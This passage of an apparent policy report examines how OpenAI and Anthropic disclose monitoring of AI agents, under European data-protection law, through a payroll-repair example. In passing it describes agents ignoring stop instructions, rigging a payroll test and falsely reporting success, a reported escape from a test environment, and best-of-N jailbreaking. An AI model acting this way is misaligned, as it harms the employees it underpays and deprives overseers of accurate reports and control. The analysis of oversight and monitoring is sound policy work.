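Neither of the 2026 systems gives the provider's researchers much to study. OpenAI could learn from a count of alerts that agents had begun to ignore stop instructions twice as often after an update. To find out why, a researcher would want the agent's reasoning and the instructions it received. The customer would have to agree to share them, and a bank, for example, might well refuse. The provider could still try to reproduce the failure with invented data if it knew roughly what kind of task to set.

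### Is it still reading if only software does it?

All three designs limit what the provider's employees see, but software still scans the text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI in the weeks after the OpenAI preview, argues that a promise about employees doesn't cover the provider's systems. To scan the salary file, the provider's software has to unlock it, wherever it is stored. When the article was published, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had released an independent audit of its design or the criteria for what counts as unsafe.

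Storing records is itself a risk, because hackers can steal them and courts can demand them. In a copyright suit brought by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs, including some that users had deleted. OpenAI said that its zero-retention customers were unaffected because it never had their data. But monitoring over time requires someone to keep that data for a while. Neither company had said whether a party suing the provider could get logs held in a customer's storage.

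Tetali, an OpenAI employee, replies in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that the right infrastructure can improve both. In confidential computing, the processor works on data inside an isolated area of hardware that even the machine's operator can't inspect. Remote attestation lets an outsider cryptographically check which program is running there. A customer could then confirm that the software reading the salary file is the agreed monitor, and that it can send out only a category and a severity.

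OpenAI is testing something close to this, called Private Inference, which is meant to hide prompts and responses from OpenAI even while the model works on them. iXBT compares it to Apple's handling of Siri requests in the cloud. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the test on November 25. Only a small group of companies has access, and OpenAI has set no date for a wider launch.

Tetali's reply is strong for people who worry about curious employees and fairly strong for those who worry about thieves. It matters to most people that no human sees their sessions, and it would be strange for a law to treat a virus scan like a colleague reading someone's letters. But the accountant also has an interest in what the monitor does with its result. A sealed monitor can still pause the payroll repair or alert the employer, and it can do either by mistake.

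Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), software that reads a salary file is processing personal data, even if no person ever looks at the file. The GDPR defines processing as any operation on personal data, whether or not by automated means.

### Does anonymization end the duty to tell users?

The GDPR does not apply to information that is truly anonymous. A Clio summary titled "Debug business software", drawn from hundreds of accounts, would very likely qualify, and Anthropic could publish it without telling anyone in the cluster. But Claude had to read the accountant's conversation to produce it. Removing identities is itself an operation on personal data, as the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data-protection authorities, said in a 2014 opinion on anonymization. The duty to tell people why a company uses their data applies to that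 step, even if the final summary is harmless.

A provider might argue that if it removes names first, the people studying the sessions never handle personal data. The EU Court of Justice dealt with a similar argument in *EDPS v SRB*, decided on September 4, 2025. In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that handles failing banks, placed the Spanish bank Banco Popular in resolution. The board later invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they were owed compensation, which depended on whether they would have done better in an ordinary insolvency. It sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the list that matched codes to people. Several commenters complained that the board's privacy statement hadn't mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU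 institutions handle personal data, agreed with them, but the EU's General Court annulled its decision in 2023.

The Court of Justice set aside the General Court's judgment. It accepted that pseudonymized data (data that can be tied to a person only with additional information, such as the list of codes) may be personal data for one holder but not for another, depending on whether the holder has means reasonably likely to identify the person. So the comments might not have been personal data in Deloitte's hands.

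That did not help the board, because the Court judged the duty to inform at the moment of collection and from the collector's point of view. The board knew who had written the comments when it gathered them, so it had to tell those people who would receive the data, whether or not Deloitte could later identify them. The Court reasoned that people need this information when they decide whether to hand over their data, and that a notice that depended on what a later recipient could work out would come too late. The case arose under the regulation for EU institutions, but the Court interprets that regulation's basic concepts in the same way as the GDPR's.

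When a person has their own Claude subscription, Anthropic is in the same position as the board. It collects the conversation and knows whose account it came from, so running the conversation through Clio later doesn't remove the duty to tell the user, which arose at collection.

At the accountant's company, the employer's position is closer to the board's, and the provider's is closer to Deloitte's. If the employer replaces the 200 names in the salary file with staff numbers before the agent opens it, the provider may be unable to identify any of the employees, and the salaries may not be personal data in its hands. The employer still has the list matching names to numbers and still has to consider what it must tell its staff about who receives their data. Replacing the names in the file also doesn't change the messages the accountant types, which may well contain a name or a signature.

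The judgment leaves room for argument. It concerned recipients, and Deloitte was helping with the same compensation decision the board had collected the comments for. A provider that studies its model's honesty may be using the data for a different purpose. However, the GDPR lists both purposes and recipients among the things people must be told at collection, so it is hard to see why the timing of disclosure would differ. The Court also applied a rule for data that people supply themselves. The 200 employees supplied nothing to the agent, and the GDPR has a separate rule, with its own deadlines and exceptions, for data obtained from other sources.

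Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards probably affect who owes users notice more than whether notice is owed at all. OpenAI may learn nothing about an identifiable person from a category and a severity, but the software has read the session to produce them. The customer stores the records and receives the alert, so it knows about the monitoring and can tell its staff. If the provider decided the purpose of the scan, it may also owe the staff notice.

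## What do AI companies tell users today?

OpenAI says on its help pages that it checks whether its agents follow instructions, but it doesn't list this check among the purposes in its European privacy policy. Anthropic justifies its monitoring of business customers mostly by the risk of misuse, although it has also mentioned misbehavior by its models. How much the payroll accountant can find out therefore depends on which document they read and whether they or their employer has the contract.

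### OpenAI's European privacy policy

Suppose the accountant lives in Dublin and repairs the payroll program through a personal ChatGPT subscription. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on August 24, covers personal use in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. In it, OpenAI says one of its purposes is to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse and to protect its systems, "including by monitoring any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms". Content includes prompts, uploaded files and data from services the user has connected. An accountant who read this would know that OpenAI may scan the salary file, but would naturally assume it was checking for misuse by the accountant.

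A table at the end of the policy lists each purpose with examples, the kinds of data involved and the legal basis. No entry mentions checking the model's conduct. The closest is the entry on providing and analyzing the service, which includes analyzing usage data to keep the service reliable and safe. But OpenAI defines usage data as information such as the features a person uses and the times of access, not the text of a session. The entry on research mentions making models safer, but its example concerns people who have left training switched on or sent feedback. Another entry covers protecting the safety and property of users and others, for example by warning parents when a teenager may be at risk.

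A lawyer could probably fit the payroll check under one of these headings, and the choice would affect whether the accountant could object to it. OpenAI tells European users that they can object to processing based on legitimate interests, a legal basis that doesn't require consent. It relies on this basis for research and for much of its misuse prevention. To provide the service, it relies at least partly on its contract with the user. OpenAI doesn't say which of these purposes covers misbehavior monitoring, so the accountant can't tell from the policy whether the right to object applies.

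The timing explains some of this, since OpenAI updated the policy ten days before releasing GPT-6 Astra and extending its monitoring for model misbehavior to outside users. But OpenAI already had this purpose in mind on August 19, when it previewed Private Safety Processing and wrote that it needed context to make sure agents stayed within their intended authority. Five days later, it told personal users in Europe only about fraud, crime and misuse.

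In the policy's one warning about the model, OpenAI explains that ChatGPT predicts likely words and can therefore get facts wrong. That would help an accountant who asked ChatGPT for the overtime rules, but it doesn't cover the possibility that an agent might change a test and report success.

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), dated May 4, describes the company's monitoring at more length. OpenAI uses automated tools and human reviewers to find content that may break the law or its terms. It may then warn the user or limit or end their access, and the user can appeal by email. All of this concerns the user's conduct. A version dated July 29, OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* (2026), has the same opening.

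### What OpenAI tells people whose agents it stops

The help page on paused chats is much more direct. OpenAI tells users of Astra models that it has a system "to ensure agents interpret and follow your instructions correctly". This is notice of the system's purpose in words an accountant can understand. However, the page's title is a question someone would ask after a chat has stopped, so an accountant whose sessions never stop has little reason to look for it.

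OpenAI's page also recommends leaving the task stopped if the accountant can't tell whether the agent acted properly. If the accountant lets it continue, the monitor stays on and may pause the chat again. On a phone, the accountant may get no detailed explanation and no way to resume, even without a zero-retention contract.

In cases of misuse, OpenAI typically warns personal users that their content may violate its policies or blocks the model's answer. It may also stop them from sharing the chat, and in a very limited set of cases it bans the account. By contrast, on its page about paused chats, OpenAI tells users that a pause doesn't necessarily mean that even the agent made a mistake.

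OpenAI explains on its page for developers, but not on its page for ordinary users, that the monitor reviews the model's reasoning as well as its actions. Neither page covers whether OpenAI's staff may read a flagged session, and neither offers a setting to turn the monitor off.

OpenAI also gives different readers different reasons for the monitor. On the help page, it says the monitor exists to protect the user's instructions. In the safety overview it published with Astra, it described the monitor as an extra layer of protection, but also as a source of "broad visibility into frontier model behavior" that could help the company improve alignment, a purpose closer to research. If the monitor catches the agent changing the payroll test, the accountant benefits from a warning that day, while OpenAI may also learn something about how its models cheat. An accountant who read only the help page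 would not know about this second use.

OpenAI's alerts to organizations are narrower still. OpenAI sorts them into possible unintended data transfer, possible unintended data access, possible unintended destructive activity, and "other". The first three match the situations on the help page, and none of them covers deception or cheating, which OpenAI's internal monitors look for. If the customer version caught the rigged payroll test at all, the employer might receive an alert marked "other", with a short description derived from that category.

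### When the employer has the contract

OpenAI's European privacy policy does not cover content that OpenAI processes for business customers, and refers to its agreements with those customers instead. If the accountant's employer buys the service, the most detailed description of how OpenAI may use the payroll session could be in a contract the accountant has never seen.

OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) supplements the company's services agreement and took effect on January 1, 2026, eight months before the release of Astra. Customers in the European Economic Area and Switzerland enter into it with OpenAI's Irish company, and other customers with its American one. The accountant and the 200 employees in the salary file are not parties to it, so they depend on the employer to read the terms and tell them what matters.

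The employer's technical staff can also read OpenAI's public documentation on data controls. OpenAI says there that it keeps "abuse monitoring logs" of API use for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or it is reasonably necessary to prevent harm. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of OpenAI's classifiers. OpenAI says it needs the logs to enforce its policies and agreements and to limit harmful uses of AI. It does not use API data to train its models unless the customer agrees.

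Approved OpenAI customers can choose a setting called Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps their content out of the abuse monitoring logs, with rare exceptions for images and files. The setting probably doesn't turn off monitoring for the model's own misbehavior, because that monitoring's coverage depends on the model and the type of request, according to OpenAI's developer page, and OpenAI monitors agents even under zero data retention. A manager could easily miss this and think the setting turns off all monitoring. Someone who read only about the logs would think OpenAI monitors only for abuse.

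The employer can avoid the misbehavior monitor by using the Chat Completions interface or a model that the monitor doesn't cover, but it would lose whatever protection the monitor provides. OpenAI doesn't present these options as privacy choices, and an accountant using the employer's payroll tool can't choose them.

If the accountant signs up for a personal account with a work email address, OpenAI may tell the employer that the account exists. If the accountant later joins the company's business account, its administrators may be able to read the accountant's content.

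### Anthropic's privacy policy for personal plans

Anthropic's revised privacy policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, listed several purposes: preventing fraud, abuse, crime and violations of its usage policy, resolving security issues, fixing errors, improving its services and doing research. The list does not explicitly include Claude's own conduct, though several of the purposes could cover it. ConductAtlas (2026), which compared the July text with the January version, recorded a further change on September 12.

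Between the January and July versions of its table of legal bases, Anthropic added users' inputs and outputs to the data it listed for debugging. By July it also defined outputs to include an agent's actions as well as its responses. An agent that rigs a test is arguably a fault in the product, so checking the payroll transcript for test-rigging might count as debugging. But most people would take "debug" to mean fixing crashes and broken buttons, and might not expect it to include checking whether Claude had lied to them.

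The other likely heading for this monitoring is research. Anthropic lets personal users opt out of having their conversations train its models, except for conversations it flags for safety review. It may use those to improve its detection of harmful content, enforce its policies, or "advance AI safety research", which could easily include a study of how Claude cheats. The January text already contained this exception.

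Anthropic told users in its summary of the July changes that they can control whether their conversations improve its models. That is true of most conversations, but not of those it flags for safety review, an exception the accountant could miss. When Anthropic trains its safety systems on content flagged for harm or a possible policy violation, it separates the content from the user's identity, but it can link the two again to enforce its terms.

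In July, Anthropic added a warning that Claude can take actions outside its own service, such as sending messages or changing files, depending on the permissions the user grants. It also made users responsible for having the right to share what they give Claude. An accountant who connected a salary file would learn from these additions that the agent could alter files and that sharing the salaries required authority, but not whether Anthropic checks what the agent did with the file.

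The same revision removed useful guidance for employees. The January text identified an employer that provides a Claude account as the data controller and directed people to the employer's policies. In July, Anthropic replaced this with a statement that its customer agreements govern its use of data from these accounts. The new statement may describe Anthropic's own obligations more precisely, but an employee can more easily ask the employer for its privacy policy than for its contract with Anthropic.

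### The dispute over 30-day retention

Until June 2026, eligible organizations could use all of Anthropic's generally available models without the company keeping their prompts. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, it began keeping prompts and outputs from those models for 30 days, even for organizations with zero-retention arrangements. Nothing changed for personal users, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

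Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the rule as a defense against misuse. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. A system that checks each request separately and then deletes it can miss the pattern. The document also cites state-sponsored espionage and campaigns to steal data for extortion. It does not mention an agent acting against its user, although a longer record would help detect that too.

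Anthropic was more specific about human review than OpenAI is about its misbehavior monitor. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can get access through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

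A business with zero data retention had to turn on storage, but only in the workspaces where it wanted to use the new models. On Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, it had to set up a separate subscription. The accountant's employer could therefore repair payroll with an older Claude model and no retention, or with Fable 5 and a 30-day record of the salary file.

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. It still considered the rule essential for catching attacks spread over many requests. A week later, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing as a way to keep zero retention. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described a similar threat, in which someone asks about a company's software weaknesses in one conversation and about remote access in another.

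According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing their data would violate privacy rules. On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers hold the stored data themselves. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* also links the change to business customers' concerns. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

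Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers and consulted security chiefs from the largest US banks. One of their complaints was that a business may have to notify all of its own customers and update its contracts if it gives another company custody of its data. Storing the data in a cloud account the business already uses avoids much of that work, but leaves open what to tell people about the scan itself.

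Anthropic did not drop the retention requirement, so the CX Today headline went too far. The November 24 version of Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gives 30-day retention as the default, and the company extended that default to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. The temporary exemption covers eligible customers' internal business applications, so it could cover the accountant's payroll repair. A company selling payroll software built on Claude would need separate terms to offer its customers zero retention. Anthropic can change or withdraw the exemption, and its real-time checks still apply to all traffic.

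Anthropic's stated reasons changed less than its storage rules did. In June, it wrote only about misuse. In September, it added "autonomous misbehavior" and reported that businesses, which have long monitored their staff for insider threats, wanted help monitoring agents. But in the November version of the Covered Models page, it again gave misuse as the reason for the rule and described automated systems that flag "harmful content". Few readers would take that phrase to include a false number in a payroll test, even though the number harms the people it underpays. Outside readers also seem to have understood the system mainly as a guard against misuse. The Stack described its purpose as detecting things like an attempt to hack another company.

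The September announcement gives security managers good reason to ask Anthropic whether it checks Claude's own behavior, but those who read only the retention rules probably wouldn't think to ask.

### Google, Microsoft and coding tools

Google covers monitoring of the model in its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, but safety reports are written mostly for specialists. An accountant deciding whether to upload a salary file is more likely to read a privacy notice or a message in the product.

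Businesses can use Claude through Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, and Anthropic applies its 30-day rule there too. A business that buys Claude from Microsoft therefore needs to know both companies' terms.

Coding tools can add another company between the user and the model's developer. Cognition, which sells autonomous software engineers, endorsed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in Anthropic's announcement and promised, in a promotional statement rather than a privacy policy, that customers' data and identities would stay with Cognition. If the system works as Cognition describes, Anthropic doesn't get the data, but Cognition still has it. A programmer would want to know which model the tool uses, whether its maker has an exemption from retention, and who receives an alert about the agent. If Cognition is the customer, the alert might go to Cognition rather than the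 programmer's employer.

### How the notices compare

The table covers public notices, not individual business contracts. "Not stated" means the company's notices do not address the point. "Not examined" means we did not check, so the company may or may not tell its users about it.

| Company and service | Is monitoring disclosed? | Is the model's misbehavior a stated purpose? | Where, and for whom? | Is human review mentioned? | Can one opt out? |
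|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, personal ChatGPT and Codex | Yes | Yes on the help page, but not in the European privacy policy | Help page, mainly for people whose chat has stopped | For misuse, yes; for misbehavior, not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, API | Yes | Yes | Developer page, for programmers | For misuse, yes; for misbehavior, not stated | No setting offered, but Chat Completions is not covered |
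| Anthropic, personal plans (July 2026 policy) | Yes | Not in the list of purposes | Privacy policy, for all personal users | Mentions "safety review" | From training, except for flagged conversations; from monitoring, not stated |
| Anthropic, business use of its most capable models | Yes | In the September announcement, but not in the retention rules | Announcement and help pages, for business customers | Yes, for flagged content | Some customers can avoid storage for now, but not real-time checks |
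| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Yes | Yes | Safety report, mostly for specialists | Not examined | Not examined |
| Microsoft | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| Cognition | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |

A company may do things that its notices don't mention. OpenAI's help page does not address whether its staff read sessions flagged for misbehavior, but the press has reported that such sessions don't routinely go to human reviewers. OpenAI could reassure many users by adding this to the help page, where they are most likely to look. Anthropic's omission is harder to interpret, because its July list of purposes doesn't show whether the company checks personal users' sessions for rigged tests.

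A notice can also lead users to expect more monitoring than a company carries out. A business that relied on OpenAI's announcement about Astra might think OpenAI was monitoring its payroll agent, even if the agent used Chat Completions and no such monitor was running.

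## Does European data-protection law require this purpose to be stated?

If a company reads agent sessions to check the model's conduct, the GDPR almost certainly requires it to tell users that this is one of its purposes, so a notice that covers only misuse by users is not enough. The company usually doesn't need users' consent. No court or regulator appears to have decided a case about misbehavior monitoring, so this conclusion depends on the wording of the GDPR, regulators' guidelines and judgments about other uses of data.

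In the simplest case, the accountant in Dublin repairs the payroll program through a personal subscription. The provider is then the controller and must notify the accountant directly.

### Is the session personal data if the monitor is checking the model?

The GDPR covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The payroll transcript clearly qualifies, even if the reviewer is looking for misbehavior by the model rather than the user. Similarly, a hospital that checks patients' scans to see whether its scanner is faulty is still processing the patients' data.

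Berrick (2025) warns in *Minding Mindful Machines*, a brief for the Future of Privacy Forum, that agents' action logs and records of user interaction may count as personal data. This could be true even of the many entries about the agent, such as its commands, their timing and their errors, because the EU Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. An examiner's comments on an exam script were therefore the candidate's personal data.

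A log entry showing that the agent opened the salary file at 2:05 p.m. on the accountant's instructions is also a record of the accountant's work. A monitor's finding that the agent altered a test without permission is mostly about the agent, but it includes a judgment about what the accountant permitted and can stop the accountant's work. A bare score from an activation probe might fall outside the definition of personal data if the provider could no longer connect it to an account, but a provider that can pause the session that produced the score can still make that connection.

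### What the notice has to say

Article 13 of the GDPR applies when a company collects data from the person concerned, including by observing what they do. At the time of collection, the company must state the purposes and legal basis of the processing. If it relies on legitimate interests, it must say what those interests are. It must also tell people about recipients, storage periods and their rights. Article 14 sets similar rules for data obtained from someone else, such as the 200 salaries the provider receives.

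Article 13 has only one exception, for information the person already has. A company that relies on it must be able to show what the person knew and when they learned it. An accountant who has read OpenAI's help page on paused chats may already know why OpenAI monitors agents, but OpenAI can't show that just by having published the page.

The most detailed guidance on wording is the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679* (2017, revised 2018). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party and brings together the national authorities, has endorsed them. They are not binding law, but they are a good indication of how a regulator would read a notice. Three common ways of describing monitoring fall short of the guidelines.

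Describing the purpose only as "research" is too vague. The Working Party lists a nearly identical phrase, "We may use your personal data for research purposes," as an example of bad practice because it doesn't make clear what kind of research the company means. An accountant who read it couldn't tell whether the company was surveying which features are popular or studying how agents cheat.

"Safety" is vague in the same way as the Working Party's examples, though it is not one of them. An AI company might use the word for blocking dangerous answers, warning parents about a teenager, keeping hackers out of accounts or checking whether an agent lied.

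"Preventing misuse" is clear enough, but most people would take it to mean misuse by a person, which is a different purpose from monitoring for the model's own misbehavior. OpenAI's European policy also mentions protecting the security of its systems, which could cover an agent that breaks out of its sandbox. That purpose would be hard to apply to an agent that alters a payroll test, because this endangers the employees' pay without harming OpenAI's systems.

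In the Working Party's examples of good practice, the company says which data it uses, how and why. A shop, for instance, says that it keeps a customer's purchase history to suggest other products. A provider could similarly say, "Our software reads your agent's sessions, including the files it opens, to check whether the agent followed your instructions." That wording would probably be specific enough to cover the warning the accountant gets, but not later research on the same session.

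The Working Party wants people to know the scope and consequences of processing in advance, so that they aren't surprised later. For complex, technical or unexpected processing, it asks companies to spell out the most important consequences separately. Few users would expect a second AI model to read their salary file to check on the first, so a general phrase like "keeping the service reliable" may not be enough. A provider could argue that the phrase covers this check, since no company lists every quality check, and the Working Party does warn against tiring readers with too much information.

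In its Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, the EDPB similarly accepts the use of personal data needed to avoid bias and errors in a model, provided the developer has clearly and specifically identified that aim within the purpose (EDPB, 2024). Checking an agent for cheating is also a search for errors, so a vaguer description would probably not be enough.

The Working Party's guidelines also recommend layered notices, in which a short first layer leads to the details. The first layer should give the purposes, the controller's identity and the person's rights, along with any processing that could surprise people or affect them most. Users shouldn't have to search for the information, and in an app it should never be more than two taps away. The full notice should also be available in one place.

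OpenAI could fix most of the problem by copying the explanation on its help page into the first layer of its European privacy policy.

### When the provider already has the session

When a monitor reads the payroll session as it runs, the data serves two purposes from the start, repairing the program and checking the agent, and the original notice should state both. A different rule, purpose limitation, applies when the provider later uses stored sessions for a purpose it didn't state when it collected them. OpenAI's replays of old conversations with different models could raise this problem, depending on what it told users at the time of collection.

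Without consent or a specific law allowing the new use, the provider must show that this use is compatible with the original purpose. Article 6(4) lists five factors for judging compatibility, which the table applies to two possible uses of a stored payroll session.

| Factor | Checking the session to warn the accountant | Studying the session to learn how models cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Close, because the accountant wanted a correct repair | Looser, because it mainly helps future users |
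| Context of collection | The accountant relies on the provider's agent | Same relationship, but the accountant may not expect to supply research material |
| Nature of the data | Salaries, perhaps with sick pay or union dues | The same, possibly kept for longer |
| Consequences | A useful warning, or a mistaken one | Little direct effect, but longer storage increases the risk of a leak |
| Safeguards | Software does the reading | Removing names, limiting access, deleting early |

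The warning would pass easily. The study would probably pass too if the provider removed identities before its researchers saw the data, but the case would be much weaker if the researchers read the raw salary file.

Article 5 also treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, provided the company applies safeguards such as using no more data than it needs. The GDPR's introductory recitals describe research broadly, including privately funded work and technological development. A planned study of why agents rig tests, with a method and published results, could well qualify. But a monitor that routinely pauses sessions is part of running a product and would be hard to justify as research.

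Even when a new purpose is compatible with the original one, Article 13(3) requires a company to tell people about it before using their data for it. Article 13 has no exception for research, so the provider must still notify the accountant.

The Working Party adds that companies should wait a reasonable time between the notice and the new use, and longer when the use is more intrusive or less expected, so that people have a chance to object. The company should announce the change in a message specifically about it, such as an email or a pop-up. The Working Party considers it insufficient and unfair to tell users to check the privacy policy regularly for updates. It also recommends that companies explain why they consider the new purpose compatible, or at least provide the explanation on request.

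### Does the provider need consent?

Consent is one of six legal bases in the GDPR, which doesn't rank it above the others. It is a poor basis for misbehavior monitoring, because the accountant could withdraw it at any time and can't give it on behalf of the 200 employees.

Processing is also lawful if it is necessary to perform a contract, but in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) the Court of Justice limited this basis to processing that is objectively indispensable to what the customer bought. A provider might argue that monitoring meets this test because the accountant paid for an agent that follows instructions. However, OpenAI sells access to its models through Chat Completions without this monitor, which makes it harder to argue that the service can't work without it.

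This leaves legitimate interests as the most likely basis. The EDPB divides the test into three parts: the company must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the rights and interests of the people affected must not override it.

**The interest** must be lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB's examples include using AI to detect fraudulent behavior and improving the detection of threats to an information system. Catching an agent that acts against its user is close to the second example. After the July escape from OpenAI's test environment and the documented cases of rigged tests, a provider could easily show that the problem is real. But describing the interest only as "safety" might not be clear enough.

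To show that monitoring is necessary, the provider must ask whether a less intrusive method would work. It could test its agents on invented payroll files, which would expose nobody's salary and might show roughly how often the agents cheat. But it couldn't tell the accountant that *this* payroll test is wrong without looking at this session. Monitoring is therefore easier to justify as necessary for warning users than for research. Warning users still wouldn't justify keeping the salary file for months.

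How well the alternative must work is less clear. The EDPB looks for less intrusive methods that achieve the purpose "just as effectively", but it also quotes an adviser to the Court of Justice who thought an adequate alternative was enough. A provider would prefer the first standard, because tests on invented data probably miss some of what happens in real work. Under the second, a regulator might find those tests good enough for research.

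The EDPB lets benefits to the person count in the balancing test, and the accountant benefits from learning that payroll is wrong. But it also says that financial data and other highly private information may seriously affect people. A leaked salary could embarrass an employee or weaken their position in a pay negotiation.

People's reasonable expectations also matter. The EDPB distinguishes processing that affects only the service a person receives, such as a warning about the accountant's own session, from processing that changes the service for everyone, such as improving the next model. In the Meta case, the Court doubted that "product improvement" could justify processing of that scale and impact when users couldn't reasonably expect it.

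People are less likely to expect a use of their data if the privacy notice leaves it out, but the EDPB says that a line in a privacy policy may not be enough to make them expect it. A provider could strengthen its case by publishing its balancing test, replacing names before anyone reads a transcript, or letting users opt out without giving a reason. These measures count as extra protection only if the GDPR doesn't already require them.

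The strongest argument for stating the purpose probably comes from a later judgment, *Mousse* (2025). The French rail-ticket seller SNCF Connect had made customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame", partly so that it could address them properly in its messages. The Court of Justice held that a company can't rely on a legitimate interest that it didn't tell customers about when it collected their data. A provider that leaves misbehavior monitoring out of its notice could therefore lose its legal basis for the monitoring, as well as violating the duty to inform.

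### The right to object

When a company relies on legitimate interests to process personal data, people can object to the processing for reasons specific to their situation. The company must then stop unless it shows compelling reasons that override the person's interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. It must also tell people about this right clearly and separately from other information.

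The accountant might object because the files contain other people's salaries. A provider can easily justify refusing to switch off misuse monitoring on request, because criminals would be the first to ask. That argument doesn't work for misbehavior monitoring, because the agent being monitored doesn't choose which users object. The provider would need other reasons, such as the risk that an unmonitored agent breaks into a stranger's server. That risk would be a good reason to keep watching for break-ins, but a weaker reason to keep checking payroll tests for an accountant who would rather check them alone.

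### Health data, union dues and other sensitive information

Article 9 gives extra protection to data on health, religion, trade-union membership and a few other subjects. Payroll files often contain such data. Sick pay reveals something about an employee's health, a deduction for union dues reveals membership, and in Germany a church-tax entry reveals religion.

A company can't use sensitive data covered by Article 9 of the GDPR on the basis of legitimate interests alone. It also needs one of the article's exceptions, such as explicit consent or a specific law on research or the public interest. An employer can rely on the employment-law exception to run payroll, but that exception doesn't cover a provider studying its model.

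In the Meta case, the Court held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban covers the whole set unless an exception applies. On a strict reading, the provider could not lawfully scan the payroll session for its own purposes if the session included even one employee's union dues.

A provider could reply that it isn't looking for union members and can't know what a file contains before opening it. The Court showed some sympathy for this kind of argument in *GC and Others* (2019), where it applied the ban to search engines only within the limits of their responsibilities, powers and capabilities. In practice, this means the ban applies when someone asks them to remove a link. It is uncertain whether a court would extend this limit to a monitor that reads everything an agent reads.

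Monitoring for misuse raises the same problem, since a misuse monitor also reads the union dues. A provider can reduce the problem by having the monitor ignore or mask such information when the check doesn't need it, but this is harder to do in a letter than in a salary table.

### Who has to tell the accountant when the employer is the customer?

If the employer buys the service, it is normally the controller and the provider is its processor. The employer must then tell the accountant and the 200 employees how it uses their data. Under Article 28(10), if a processor breaks the GDPR by deciding the purposes and means of processing itself, it counts as the controller for that processing.

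Some misbehavior monitoring arguably falls within a processor's job. Article 32 requires both processors and controllers to protect personal data against accidental or unlawful alteration and destruction. An agent that overwrites a salary file alters or destroys such data, so a provider that watches for this and alerts the employer can argue that it is securing the data it was hired to handle.

This argument is weaker when the provider wants to learn about its models. OpenAI gave gaining visibility into model behavior as one reason for its monitor. The employer didn't hire OpenAI to study how Astra cheats, and the results go into OpenAI's future products. For that use, OpenAI looks like a controller. Calling it a processor in the contract wouldn't change this, because the roles depend on who actually decides why and how to use the data.

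The parties have three lawful ways to arrange this:

- The employer can instruct the provider to monitor the agent, for the employer's benefit. The employer then includes the monitoring in its own notice.
- The provider can openly act as a separate controller for its own research. It then needs its own legal basis and has to inform the accountant, while the employer needs a legal basis for passing on the data.
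- They can decide the purposes together and become joint controllers. They must then agree who informs people, and make the essence of that agreement available to them.

The Court's reasoning in *EDPS v SRB* suggests that under the second arrangement, the employer would also have to mention the provider as a recipient.

OpenAI's European privacy policy excludes business content that the company processes "on behalf of" its customers. Strictly speaking, research for OpenAI's own benefit isn't done on a customer's behalf, so the exclusion may not apply to it. Even then, an accountant using an employer's account wouldn't find this purpose mentioned in the policy, or in the employer's notice if the employer didn't know about the research.

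### What does the provider owe the 200 employees?

The employees never used the agent, so Article 14 applies to them. A controller that gets someone's data from another source must normally inform that person within a month. It must also say what kinds of data it has and where it got them.

Article 14(5)(b) makes exceptions where informing people is impossible, would take disproportionate effort, or would seriously impair the purpose of the processing. The Working Party reads these exceptions narrowly and says companies shouldn't routinely claim disproportionate effort unless they are processing data for archiving, research or statistics.

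Its own examples are more generous than this suggests. A large hospital that asks every patient to name two next of kin doesn't have to contact all of those relatives, because there are too many of them. An AI provider is in a similar position, since its customers' agents may open files about millions of people. For the employees in the salary file, it may have only names and salaries, and the GDPR doesn't make a company gather more data just to identify people it would otherwise have to inform. Writing to the employees would also mean extracting their names from the file, which would intrude on them more than the scan did.

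So the provider can probably rely on disproportionate effort, but it must weigh that effort against the effect on the employees of not knowing, and record its reasoning. It must also protect the employees' interests, for example by deleting the file soon, and make the information public. A provider that publishes no statement about monitoring business sessions for model misbehavior fails this last requirement.

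The employer has a much weaker claim to the exception. It knows all 200 employees and could reach them with one email.

A provider could also try to rely on the exception for serious impairment. The Working Party's example is a bank that reports a suspicious transfer and may not tip off the account holder. That reasoning fits some misuse investigations, but the employees in the salary file aren't suspects, and neither is the accountant when the monitor is checking the agent. Even the bank should tell all its customers, when they open an account, that it may use their data to detect money laundering. A provider could likewise give general notice and still keep a particular investigation secret.

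### The Italian case against OpenAI

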